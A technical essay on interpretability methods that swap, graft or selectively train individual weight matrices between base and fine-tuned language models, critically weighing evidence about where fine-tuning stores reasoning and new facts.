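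The value-output pair keeps all of its freedom to change coordinates, because rotary position embeddings don't act on it. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make a model easier to store at low precision, uses the value-output rotations and leaves out the query-key ones as too few to help. So in a rotary model, swapping the value or output matrix alone is more likely to cause a coordinate mismatch than swapping the query matrix alone.

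Qwen3 normalizes queries and keys, which limits the pair further by canceling any overall factor in either matrix. Trained gains are applied afterward, and scaling one up can still be offset by scaling the other down. The normalization also divides each score by the lengths of the query and the key, so the four-term expansion is no longer exact.

Heads that share keys and values must also share the coordinates for them. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, for full-rank matrices, equivalent grouped-query blocks differ in each group by one invertible matrix for queries and keys and another for values and outputs. In TinyLlama, sharing leaves four such pairs per layer instead of 32. But it also makes the smallest complete unit larger, because a change to the coordinates of a shared key matrix requires compensating changes to the query weights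 of all eight heads that use it.

### Feedforward neurons and normalization gains

A SwiGLU neuron with gate column $g$, up column $p$ and down row $r$ adds

$$\sigma(w\,g)\,(w\,p)\;r$$

to the residual stream. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that multiplying $p$ by any positive number and dividing $r$ by the same number leaves this unchanged. Each of TinyLlama's 5,632 neurons per layer has its own free factor. The factor can even be −1, in which case exchanging the up column alone would reverse the sign of everything the neuron writes.

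No other weight can compensate for a larger gate column, because the gate column acts inside the nonlinear function $\sigma$, and doubling the input of Swish doesn't double its output. In feedforward networks without a gate, whether the output matrix can compensate for a rescaled input matrix depends on the activation function. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) shows that rescaling the two matrices in opposite directions preserves the network's output exactly for ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone, but not for the smooth function GELU.

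The order of the neurons is also arbitrary. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (Horoi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes how shuffling the neurons leaves the block's output unchanged if the gate, up and down weights all move together. Two models that differ by such a shuffle compute the same function, but exchanging only the up matrix pairs each neuron's gate with some other neuron's up column and makes the block's output useless. Exchanging only the gate matrix causes the same problem.

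Shuffles are possible here, but general rotations aren't. Ferrando and colleagues explain that applying a nonlinear function to each entry separately prevents such rotations, and they take this as a reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful. That reason doesn't apply to the single entries of a value vector, because any rotation of the vector works equally well.

Exchanging a weight matrix between two models can introduce a scale error if their normalization gains differ. The query, key and value matrices of a layer all receive input scaled by the same gains. Suppose the first model has a gain of 2 for some entry where the second has a gain of 1, and the corresponding row in each of its three matrices is half as large as the second's. The two models compute the same thing, but copying the first model's query matrix into the second without the gain halves that entry's contribution to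 every query. Multiplying the gains into the matrices of both models before the exchange avoids this, and the exchanged matrix then includes any changes fine-tuning made to the gains.

### Models with a shared starting point

Two independently trained models could differ in all of these ways. They could also differ by a rotation of the whole residual stream, since Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating every matrix that interacts with the stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Even a complete head moved between two such models would read from and write to the wrong directions. But a fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights. A defender of single-matrix swaps can argue that a short period of further training is unlikely to change the coordinates, so in practice the two models share them.

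There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Moving from weights (1, 1) towards (2, 0.5) along the path where their product stays at 1 doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component along that path, and plain gradient descent with very small steps doesn't drift along it. However, developers usually fine-tune with optimizers such as AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately and shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Both can move a model along the path.

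The starting coordinates also influence what the model learns. In an example from Kim's paper on training trajectories, the loss depends only on the product of a query weight and a key weight, and the first step of Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, lowers both weights by the same small amount $\eta$. If the weights start at (1, 1), replacing either one alone with its updated value lowers the product by $\eta$. If they start at (2, 0.5), replacing the query weight lowers the product by $0.5\eta$, and replacing the key weight lowers it by $2\eta$. Swap experiments would thus divide the effect equally between the two matrices in the first case and attribute four times as much to the key in the second, even though the base models computed the same function and the task and optimizer were the same. Each result would be correct for its own pair of models, but we would learn little about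 the task from either split. The effect on training can be large. When Kim rescaled matrix pairs in a checkpoint of a model with 123.8 million parameters and resumed training, the validation loss barely changed at the restart, but by the end perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than in the run without rescaling.

Kim's study of gradients gives a rough idea of how far apart the coordinates of real models are. For eight public checkpoints, it measured the factor that would give the two matrices of a pair equal overall size, and found values from 0.837 to 1.077. Two equivalent models at opposite ends of this range would differ by a factor of about 1.29, so a single swap could change every score by almost 30%. I don't expect a fine-tuned model to end up that far from its own base, but these checkpoints aren't base and fine-tuned pairs, and overall size doesn't measure rotations.

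Horoi and colleagues provide more direct evidence from three models in the Llama 3.1 family. They took the weight difference between Nemotron, a reasoning model, and Llama-3.1-Instruct, from which Nvidia built it, and added it to Tulu 3, which another group had fine-tuned separately from the same base model. Tulu 3's average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 63.3%. When they first aligned Tulu 3's coordinates with those of Llama-3.1-Instruct, it rose to 63.8% or 64.4%, depending on the alignment method. Since alignment added little, the models' coordinates were probably already close. But adding the differences for all matrices at once could hide a mismatch that would matter for a single matrix. The alignment may also have changed the model's function slightly, because the published step for queries and keys allows any rotation, whereas Llama 3.1's rotary embeddings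 permit only rotations within planes.

For a particular pair of models, the easiest check is to swap the query matrix alone, the key matrix alone, and both together. In the example with weights of 2 and 0.5, these swaps multiply the scores by 2, 0.5 and 1. Large effects from each matrix alone that vanish when both are swapped suggest that the models use different coordinates. A more thorough check is to align the fine-tuned model with the base model, using only changes that preserve its function, and then repeat the swap. If the result stays the same, it wasn't caused by a mismatch that the alignment could have removed.

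A low *loss barrier* between two models doesn't show that single matrices are safe to exchange, although it is another common test of whether the models are compatible. The test averages their weights in varying proportions and measures how much the averaged model's loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' losses. Suppose the query and key weights are (1, 1) in one model and (2, 0.5) in the other. Halfway between them, the weights are 1.5 and 0.75, and their product is 1.125 instead of 1. This is the largest product along the line, so attention scores are never more than 12.5% too high. Putting the second model's query weight alone into the first model doubles the scores.

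### Safer units and what they hide

Exchanging the query and key matrices together avoids the problem of their shared coordinates and includes the cross term. For a given input, the change in the head's scores then depends only on the two models' query-key products. But the experimenter can no longer tell whether fine-tuning changed the scores through the query at "in" or the key at "Colosseum".

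The query-key product can still partly identify which matrix fine-tuning changed. A head's score depends on the residual stream at the attended position only through the 64 directions that its key matrix reads, and changing coordinates by $G$ doesn't alter these directions. If the fine-tuned product depends on a direction at that position that the base product didn't, fine-tuning must have changed the key matrix. Likewise, a new direction at the querying position means that the query matrix changed. If fine-tuning only changed how strongly the head combines directions it already read, the change may not belong to either matrix in particular.

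Exchanging a head's value and output matrices together doesn't show whether the head now extracts different information or writes the same information differently. Exchanging all four of the head's matrices also captures the interaction between where it attends and what it copies. For example, attending to "Colosseum" may help only if the value and output matrices can carry something about Rome. But this exchange doesn't show whether the attention or the copying changed. Sun and colleagues exchange a head's query and output weights, which are one half of the query-key product and one half of the value-output product, so differences in coordinates can still affect both.

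Kim's study of gradients gives some support for using whole heads. Kim rescaled the heads of trained models without changing their predictions and compared rankings of the most important heads before and after. When Kim ranked heads by the size of their gradients, only one of the top three stayed the same in the median of 66 tests. When Kim ranked them by the effect of removing the whole head, all three stayed the same in every test. This shows that the removal effect doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, but it doesn't show that a head is the right unit for explaining a behaviour.

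In a feedforward block, the natural small unit to exchange is a neuron's gate column, up column and down row. Exchanging all three removes the problem of scale, but still assumes that the same neuron has the same place in both models. Exchanging the whole block removes that assumption too, but no longer separates the effects of its thousands of neurons. The three-part exchange can't distinguish a neuron that now activates in different contexts from one that produces a different output when it activates. Exchanging the gate column alone is a reasonable follow-up if the neurons match, since no other weight can compensate for a rescaled gate column, but exchanging the up column or the down row alone is harder to justify.

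Sharing keys and values across heads makes the units even larger. In TinyLlama, a complete query-key unit is one shared key projection and the query weights of eight heads, a quarter of the layer's heads. Giving one head its own copy of the key projection allows a finer exchange, but the hybrid no longer has the architecture of either model.

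## Swapping or training one kind of matrix throughout the model

Researchers swapped weights between versions of other networks before they did so with language models. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image classifiers, reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training, and tested the result without retraining. This is a necessity test in which the untrained network takes the place of the base model. In a small classifier for handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its random starting weights ruined the classifier, while resetting any later layer did little harm. They called layers like the first one critical and the others ambient. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict which kind it was.

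A trained network may rely on a group of layers even when resetting any one of them does little harm. In ResNet-152, a much deeper image network, resetting a single block raised the error on CIFAR-10 images from 8.54% to 8.74% on average, but resetting all the ambient layers at once gave poor results. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the network could learn the task with most of its blocks frozen at their random starting weights. Training only the remaining blocks gave an error of 9.17%, almost as low as when every block was trained.

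Shao and Wu later used both methods on language models, changing one kind of matrix in every layer instead of every matrix in one layer. They concluded that the output projection $W_O$ is the most important kind of matrix for reasoning, or even the only important one.

### How far each kind of matrix moves

Their first evidence was the size of the weight differences between Qwen2.5 base models of several sizes and DeepSeek's reasoning versions of them. They measured each matrix's difference by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters (14B and 32B), the norm for the output projection was at least twice that for any other kind of matrix. In the 1.5B pair, it was the largest in the attention block and the second largest overall.

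This norm depends on the size of a matrix as well as on how much each entry changes. In TinyLlama, the output projection has eight times as many entries as the key projection, so if every entry changed by the same amount, the output projection's norm would be $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as large. This makes the comparison with key and value matrices unfair in models whose heads share keys and values. Size doesn't explain why the output projection also has a larger norm than the query matrix, which has the same shape in these models, or the feedforward matrices, which have more entries.

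Other measures of movement may give a different ranking. *TopoTuner* (2026) divides each entry's change by the entry's original size and averages the results. It then ranks all the attention matrices in a model from 0 for the largest drift to 1 for the smallest. The key matrices had an average rank of 0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.71 in Mistral-7B, but 0.29 in Qwen3-8B, where they had moved more than most. The paper nevertheless recommends training only value and output matrices, on the grounds that queries and keys drift little. Entries that started close to zero also have a large influence on its measure.

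Shao and Wu also plotted the relative changes of individual weights and found two peaks for the output projection, whereas every other kind of matrix had one peak around zero. But they had clipped the values to the range from −1 to 1, which can pile up large changes at both ends. The two peaks may therefore partly reflect the same large movement that the norm had already measured.

How much a matrix changes during fine-tuning is a poor guide to its importance, as Panigrahi and colleagues found for individual weights. Shao and Wu acknowledged that the pattern might be a coincidence and then swapped the matrices.

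### Copying the output projection into a base model

They built three hybrids from the 1.5B pair and tested them on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong high-school students. Each hybrid was the base model with some kinds of matrix replaced in all layers. The numbers of problems solved follow from the reported accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy | Problems solved | Average answer length in tokens |
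|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| Base with fine-tuned output projections | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
| Base with fine-tuned query, key and value matrices | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| Base with fine-tuned feedforward matrices | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
| Reasoning model | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

One problem was to find how long a walk takes at a given speed. The hybrid with new output projections worked through it and reached the correct answer, 204 minutes. The hybrid with new queries, keys and values generated a statement that a calculation had returned 12, and the one with new feedforward matrices repeated phrases about walking faster.

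The output projections score 0.8 on Sun and colleagues' scale for the sufficiency test, close to the full effect of 1, but that score rests on four problems. In the most favourable case, the hybrid solved both of the base model's problems and four more. If the swap had made no real difference, each of those four would have been equally likely to favour either model, and all four would have favoured the same one with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 1/8$. The loss of two problems after swapping the queries, keys and values is even weaker evidence. For the feedforward hybrid, the garbled text is stronger evidence than the score.

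The comparison between hybrids also favours the output projection for a reason unrelated to reasoning. Copying query, key, value, gate or up matrices without the fine-tuned normalization gains can cause a scale error. The output projection avoids this error because it takes the heads' averaged values directly as input. The two failed hybrids also combined three kinds of fine-tuned matrix with original matrices, and this mismatch may have made them fail even if the fine-tuned matrices contained something useful.

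In the 7B and larger models, the same swap brought no notable gain in accuracy and did no harm, but it still made the answers longer. Shao and Wu therefore found longer answers at every size. In the 1.5B pair, whose base model already specializes in mathematics, longer answers may have been enough for the model to solve a few more problems.

Shao and Wu attribute the failure to the normalization gains, which differ more between the two models at larger sizes. They tried copying the fine-tuned gains along with the output projections, but the hybrid still could not reason effectively. They suspect that the remaining base weights don't work with the new gains.

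This explanation may be correct, but it weakens the claim about the output projection. When only the output projections are new, every other matrix in the base model keeps the gains it was trained with. If this hybrid can't reason because its gains are old, then the fine-tuned model's reasoning depends partly on the new gains, and the output projections alone would not be sufficient.

Another group, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), later tested a similar idea with a different choice of matrices in *Beyond Learning*. They ranked matrices by how much the average size of their outputs differed between two models, then copied the highest-ranked ones from the stronger model into the weaker. With answers of up to 512 tokens, copying 64 matrices from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B into the base version raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 6% to 14%, compared with 30% for the instruction-tuned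 model. Of the 64 matrices, 57 belonged to attention blocks, but the published counts don't separate output projections from the rest.

This is weak evidence that a few matrices contain an ability. The test had only 50 problems, and the gain was from three solved to seven. Yoon and colleagues also tried five numbers of matrices and reported the best result for each answer length, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Copying more matrices did not always help. Their most striking figure, a "recovery" of 300% between two Phi models, comes from a test in which the weaker model solved three problems, the stronger one four and the hybrid six, all with answers limited to 32 tokens.

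Replacing a matrix in every layer also doesn't show which layers matter. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) skipped one layer at a time in models that reason about images and found that mathematical reasoning depended mostly on the late layers. But skipping a layer also removes everything that layer learned in pretraining, so the result doesn't show where fine-tuning made its changes.

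### Training selected matrices

Because the exchange no longer improved accuracy in larger models, Shao and Wu instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its 14B counterpart on 1,000 worked solutions. In each run, they froze all but a chosen set of weights. They always trained the normalization gains, and they also had to train the embeddings and the unembedding matrix because fine-tuning failed to converge otherwise.

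| Weights trained, besides the gains | AIME 2024 (32B) | MATH-500 (32B) | GPQA Diamond (32B) | AIME 2024 (14B) | MATH-500 (14B) | GPQA Diamond (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, gains also unchanged) | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 | 0.133 | 0.810 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings and unembedding | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 | 0.133 | 0.722 | 0.414 |
| The same plus output projections | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 | 0.266 | 0.848 | 0.485 |
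| The same plus all attention matrices | 0.300 | 0.886 | 0.525 | 0.233 | 0.854 | 0.490 |
| All weights | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 | 0.266 | 0.872 | 0.530 |

MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

These results are much more reliable than those from the swap. Training the output projections as well let the larger model solve 67 more MATH-500 problems and the smaller one 63 more, far more than chance would explain. Part of this improvement made up for a loss, since training only the embeddings, unembedding and gains had made both models worse. But the models with trained output projections also beat the original models on all three tests.

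With the query, key and value matrices frozen, each head keeps its rules for choosing positions and extracting information from them. Training changes how that information enters the residual stream, along with the embeddings, the unembedding and the gains. For these two models, those changes were enough to improve reasoning.

Training only the output projections did not match full fine-tuning on the two tests other than AIME. In the 32B model, it achieved about 77% of the full gain on MATH-500 but only 33% on GPQA Diamond. In the 14B model, the figures were 61% and 44%. Shao and Wu note that the loss curve for full training showed signs of overfitting, and suggest that the feedforward matrices were memorizing the examples. The fully trained models still did better on new problems.

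The preprint's table also lacks the most direct test of the main claim, a run that trains the query, key and value matrices while freezing the output projection. No run trains only the feedforward matrices alongside the embeddings, either. Adding queries, keys and values after the output projection brought little gain, but this doesn't show what they could have achieved without it. Two kinds of matrix might each be able to support most of the improvement, in which case whichever is added second will seem unimportant.

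Experiments on other tasks suggest that this is a real possibility. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) used *low-rank adapters*, small trained additions to frozen matrices, in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In the 3B model, training only the query, key and value matrices gave 44.87% accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 93.69% for training every kind of matrix. Training only the feedforward matrices came within one percentage point of training every kind, on average. By Shao and Wu's reasoning, these results would mean that the new ability is located in the feedforward matrices.

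Training the value matrix alone can also work well. Reviewing earlier work, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that it often works better than training the query or key matrix alone. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, it performed about as well as training all the matrices. A head's value and output matrices act only through their product, so a run that trained only the value matrices would be a particularly useful comparison for Shao and Wu's.

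Shao and Wu also conjecture that the other matrices are mainly responsible for conversation. To test this, they set one kind of matrix at a time to zero in layers 5 to 30 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B. The model could still reply sensibly when this was done to the value or output matrices, but it produced nonsense for any of the other five kinds.

These seven tests involve only three different models. Zero queries and zero keys both make every attention score zero, so each head averages over all earlier positions equally. Zero values and a zero output projection both remove the attention block's contribution, so the test can't separate the effects of those two matrices. A zero in any of the three feedforward matrices removes the feedforward block's contribution, because $\sigma(0) = 0$ and the block multiplies the other factors together. The model could continue one particular conversation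 with no attention in 26 layers, but not with uniform attention in those layers.

The two kinds of matrix did have different effects when their weights were random, since the replies stayed on topic with a random output projection but not with random value matrices. Shao and Wu judged this informally too, from one conversation, although they saw similar patterns in others.

### Changes trained into a single matrix

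An experimenter can also decide in advance where fine-tuning will store a behaviour, by attaching an adapter to one matrix and freezing everything else. The smallest adapter has *rank one*. It adds the product of a column and a row to the matrix, so that for an input $z$,

$$z\,(W + a^\top b) = zW + (z \cdot a)\, b$$

The adapter measures how far the input points along $a$ and adds that multiple of $b$ to the output.

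In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) put rank-one adapters on the feedforward down-projection and trained the models on bad medical advice. They chose this matrix because it writes directly to the residual stream. The adapter therefore adds a single direction to the stream, a direction that Soligo and colleagues (2025) later analysed.

If the only change to a model is a single adapter on a down-projection, adding the adapter to the base model produces the whole change in behaviour, and removing it restores the base model exactly. The down-projection therefore passes both the sufficiency and the necessity test by design. We can't tell from these tests whether ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, with every matrix free to change, would have put the behaviour in that matrix.

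The adapter doesn't produce bad advice by itself either. The direction it writes has an effect only because later layers respond to it. A researcher who patches in attention head outputs from the base model may well find several later heads whose base outputs restore good advice. Those heads have the same weights in both models, so copying their weights would change nothing. They are part of the route by which the changed down-projection affects the answer.

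### Whether a matrix can carry a behaviour or does carry it

These experiments support two different claims, that a matrix can carry a behaviour (some setting of its weights would produce it) and that it does carry the behaviour in a particular fine-tuned model. An older dispute about editing facts shows that the first claim can easily be true when the second is false.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a rank-one edit to the down-projection of one layer. Its developers had used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, to help choose that layer. In causal tracing, the experimenter adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". The experimenter then restores the clean activation at one place and measures how much of the prediction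 returns.

Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found essentially no relationship between the size of the tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits there. A positive relationship would be expected if facts were best edited where they are stored. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

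Part of the reason is that ROME worked in almost every layer, which left little variation to explain. In every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, its edits achieved over 96% of the largest possible increase in the probability of the new answer. However, they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. The layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They hypothesized that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

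This finding shows that a successful edit in one layer is poor evidence that the original fact was stored there. Causal tracing may still correctly identify the activations that contain a fact. Hase and colleagues caution that they used short English prompts about simple facts, and that larger models may behave differently.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes the same point about attention heads and truthfulness. Earlier researchers had found the 16 heads, of the 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those outputs made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch first repeated this with random sets of 16 heads, which did much worse. This looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

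They then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit that training could find. In each layer, they trained a rank-one change to the output projection:

$$W_O' = W_O + a^\top b\, W_O$$

Here $b$ is zero except in the entries that belong to the chosen heads. With this method, editing the 16 selected heads improved truthfulness about as much as editing all heads, but editing random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads, one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as editing all heads, though none of the five had distinguished true answers from false ones well. The selected heads had seemed special mainly because the fixed vectors suited them better.

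In an edit to a single head, the vector $b$ is limited to that head but $a$ is not, so the size of the edit can depend on the outputs of every head in the layer. This makes it less surprising that editing one head is enough, but it doesn't make the original inference valid, since edits at every location had the same freedom.

Wang and Veitch conclude that successful editing provides little or no evidence of localization. They suggest that a strong localization claim would require the location to be unique, or at least necessary. But uniqueness seems too strict a requirement for a claim about one fine-tuned model. If many matrices could have carried a behaviour and training happened to use one, that one still carries it. Their experiment shows that we can't identify that matrix by training a new edit and seeing whether it works.

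Shao and Wu's training runs have the same limitation. The optimizer could choose any output projections that improved the answers, so the runs show that these matrices can produce much of the improvement when the embeddings and gains also change, but not that they account for it in a fully fine-tuned model. The swap in the 1.5B pair is evidence about the fully fine-tuned case, because its output projections came from a model in which every matrix had changed. Nobody had trained them to work with the base model's other matrices, so success would be stronger evidence than success after training. But the model solved only four more problems after the swap, and the improvement disappeared in larger models.

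Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning does little to show whether attention or feedforward weights are responsible for a change. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compared them in a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason with tools, using CKA, a measure of how similar two sets of activations are. Similarity fell smoothly from layer to layer for both attention and feedforward outputs, and was slightly lower for the feedforward outputs. The paper attributes this to both blocks reading a residual stream that has already drifted, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either block's weights.

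The necessity test, which restores the base model's output projections in the fully fine-tuned reasoning model, would be more informative. If reasoning collapsed, the experimenter would still have to rule out that any swap of this size breaks the model, for example by restoring another kind of matrix instead and by checking whether the model can still hold an ordinary conversation.

Comparisons with other locations can change the conclusion, as *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found in a related experiment on activations. It used pairs of checkpoints from two model families, Tulu and OLMo, that differed in how strongly a cue in the prompt swayed their answers. Copying one checkpoint's attention weights $a_{ij}$ into the other, in a band of middle layers, transferred 72% to 73% of the difference in Tulu and 61% to 62% in OLMo. Ten comparison sets that avoided the suspected layers transferred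 between −29% and 14%. But two random sets in Tulu that included layer 17 transferred 63% to 74%, so the experiment failed the specificity test set in advance. A further experiment tested layer 17 separately from the middle band.

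## Replacing weights at chosen token positions

A fine-tuned matrix copied into a base model acts on every word of the prompt, so the swaps described so far don't show at which word the new weights matter. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model that Keanu Reeves starred in a film with Meryl Streep, and the prompt is "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with". The model might retrieve Streep's name while processing "Reeves" and carry it forward, or retrieve it only at "with", where the model has to predict the name. To find out, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, used fine-tuned weights at some words and base weights at others. They call this method Dynamic Weight Grafting, which became the title of a later version of the paper.

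### A separate mask for each word

The method extends the mask that Panigrahi and colleagues used. They worked with encoder-only models, which read a whole text at once instead of generating it word by word. For each task, their search produced one mask, and so one hybrid model that used the same weights at every word.

Nief and colleagues give the mask a second index, the token position $t$:

$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{base}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

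Each component $c$ at each position is thus a mechanism that an experimenter can replace separately. A mask whose only 1 is for the query matrix of layer 12 at "with" changes the queries at that word but not at the other six.

According to Nief and colleagues, a mask without token positions can test only whether some weights are sufficient. That seems too strict, since an experimenter can also test whether weights are necessary by restoring their base values under a fixed mask. Adding token position as a second index lets the experimenter run either test at a particular token. It also produces hybrids that no training could produce, because no single set of weights computes them.

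### The method on one prompt

In this example, each word counts as one token, although real tokenizers often split names. The mask assigns fine-tuned weights to "Keanu", "Reeves" and "with", and base weights to the other words.

The program runs the words through the network one at a time. It loads the fine-tuned weights, looks up "Keanu" in the fine-tuned embedding table, runs the vector through every layer and saves each layer's keys and values in a cache. It then does the same for "Reeves", where attention also uses the saved keys and values from "Keanu". For "starred", "in", "a" and "movie", it loads the base weights. Base matrices compute the queries at these words, but attention to the actor's name uses the saved keys and values, which the fine-tuned matrices computed. At "with", the program loads the fine-tuned weights again, then uses the base model's unembedding matrix to turn the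 last vector into probabilities for the next token.

Leaving rotary embeddings aside, we can write down which model supplies each matrix when position $i$ reads from position $j$. With $(i)$ marking the weights in use at position $i$, a head's score and the vector it adds are

$$\frac{u_i\, W_Q^{(i)} \big(W_K^{(j)}\big)^{\!\top} u_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_{ij}\; u_j\, W_V^{(j)}\, W_O^{(i)}$$

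When one word attends to another, the query and output matrices come from the weights at the first word, and the key and value matrices come from the weights at the second. If "with" attends to "Reeves" and only "with" has fine-tuned weights, the head compares fine-tuned queries with base keys and applies the fine-tuned output matrix to values from the base value matrix. Replacing every matrix at one word therefore mixes the two models within the query-key and value-output pairs, whose products determine what a head does. The matrices in each pair come from the same model only if both words use that model's weights.

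### Films, models and the measure of success

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four small models: GPT2-XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, so it was a base model only in the sense that this experiment started from it. They generated 1,000 film records for each of three datasets, giving each film two actors, a city, a year and box-office earnings. They used five article templates and five question-and-answer templates to turn each set of records into just under 10,000 training examples. One dataset paired invented films with real actors, another invented both, and the third shuffled the casts of real films. The results were similar for all three, so it made little difference whether the names were new to the model, or whether the added facts contradicted old ones.

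The experiment used two kinds of test prompt, the headline "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with" and a question that ends "A: An actor named". One training template has almost the same wording as the question, so the experiment mostly tests retrieval in familiar phrasing. The headline's last word might matter because it is last or because it is the preposition that introduces the co-star. Llama gave similar results on the question, even though "named" is not a preposition. This suggests that the last word matters because of its position.

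The measure is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name is among the five most probable next tokens. Nief and colleagues chose it because a model may reasonably continue with the film's title or "the" instead of a name, and several tokens, such as "R", "Rob" and "Robert", can begin the same name.

### Results for the entity and the last word

The main experiment replaced either all the weights at a position or none of them. The headline has three parts: the *entity* (the name "Keanu Reeves"), the middle words and the last word. Nief and colleagues tested all eight ways of assigning two models to these parts.

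| "Keanu Reeves" | "starred in a movie" | "with" | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | base | near zero |
| fine-tuned | base | base | 28% in GPT2-XL, the model in which this works best |
| base | base | fine-tuned | 53% in Gemma; much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the other two |
| fine-tuned | base | fine-tuned | all or nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, in all four |
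| base | fine-tuned | base | near zero in all four |
| base | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | higher than with "with" alone, except in Gemma |
| fine-tuned | fine-tuned | base | near zero, except in GPT2-XL |
| fine-tuned | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | 100% in Gemma |

Nief and colleagues infer two routes by which fine-tuned weights supply a new fact. In the *enrichment* route, fine-tuned weights add the fact to the residual stream at the entity, and base weights can read it from there. In the *recall* route, fine-tuned weights at the last word retrieve the fact even though the base model processed the entity. They conclude that fine-tuned weights at either position can be enough alone, and that they are necessary in at least one of the two.

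The fourth and fifth rows are strong evidence that the entity and the last word are the positions that matter most. Using fine-tuned weights at only these two positions gives almost the full effect, while using them at all the other positions gives almost none. Either position alone can be sufficient, but only for some facts in some models, and on this prompt the best evidence for each position comes from a different model.

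In Gemma, Llama and Pythia, the seventh row also supports a stronger claim than the one Nief and colleagues make. Restoring base weights at the last word, "with", brings accuracy close to zero even though every other word keeps its fine-tuned weights. The fine-tuned weights at that word are therefore necessary in these three models, and only GPT2-XL retains much accuracy without them.

This doesn't prove that the fact is missing at the entity in those three models, because base weights at "with" may fail to predict any name. Nief and colleagues publish five randomly chosen predictions from GPT2-XL with base weights at both the entity and the last word, and in all five the most probable continuation is "her" or "his". A co-star's name could be present in the residual stream at "Reeves" and still be less probable than such words in the output. One could check this by using weights at "with"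 that were fine-tuned on the format of the film texts but on none of the facts being tested. If the model then predicted the name, the information must have come from the entity position.

Fine-tuned weights at the middle words achieve nothing alone, but in Pythia and GPT2-XL, adding them to fine-tuned weights at "with" raised accuracy a great deal. Nief and colleagues suggest that the model can also retrieve the fact at a word such as "starred", from an entity that base weights processed, and that the fact then passes to the last word. This third route would not need retrieval at the entity or at the last word, although the last word would still have to pass the answer on.

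### What counts as a correct answer

Top-5 accuracy makes the single routes look more reliable than they would be in use. Of five randomly chosen predictions from Gemma with fine-tuned weights only at the last word, four count as correct, but the right name ranks first in only one. In another, the correct token "Uta" ranks fifth with a probability of 0.8%, while "John" has 90%, so a user would see the wrong co-star.

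Some successes may be lucky guesses. "John" is among the ten most probable tokens in four of the five predictions, which suggests that the weights at the last word have partly learned which first names are common in the training data. The base model's near-zero score doesn't rule this out, since it often doesn't predict a first name. A better baseline would use weights fine-tuned on the same actors in different pairings. Any accuracy above that baseline would have to come from the facts themselves.

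A threshold can also exaggerate how much the two positions depend on each other. Suppose the right name needs 3 more points of score to reach the top five, and each position adds 2. Neither position alone gives a correct answer, but both together do, even though their contributions are purely additive. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) offers some independent support for additive contributions. It studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several distinct mechanisms that each add to the score of the correct answer. Those facts came from pretraining, so the result need not apply to recently learned films, but it is a reason to look at the score of the right name as well as its rank.

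Nief and colleagues also report that hybrids sometimes put most of their probability on common tokens such as "the" or punctuation. They suspect that mixing features from two models makes the hybrid's predictions uncertain, so it assigns high probability to words that are frequent in any text. If so, restoring the base weights at one word may lower accuracy even if that word played no part in retrieving the fact.

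### Which components matter at the last word

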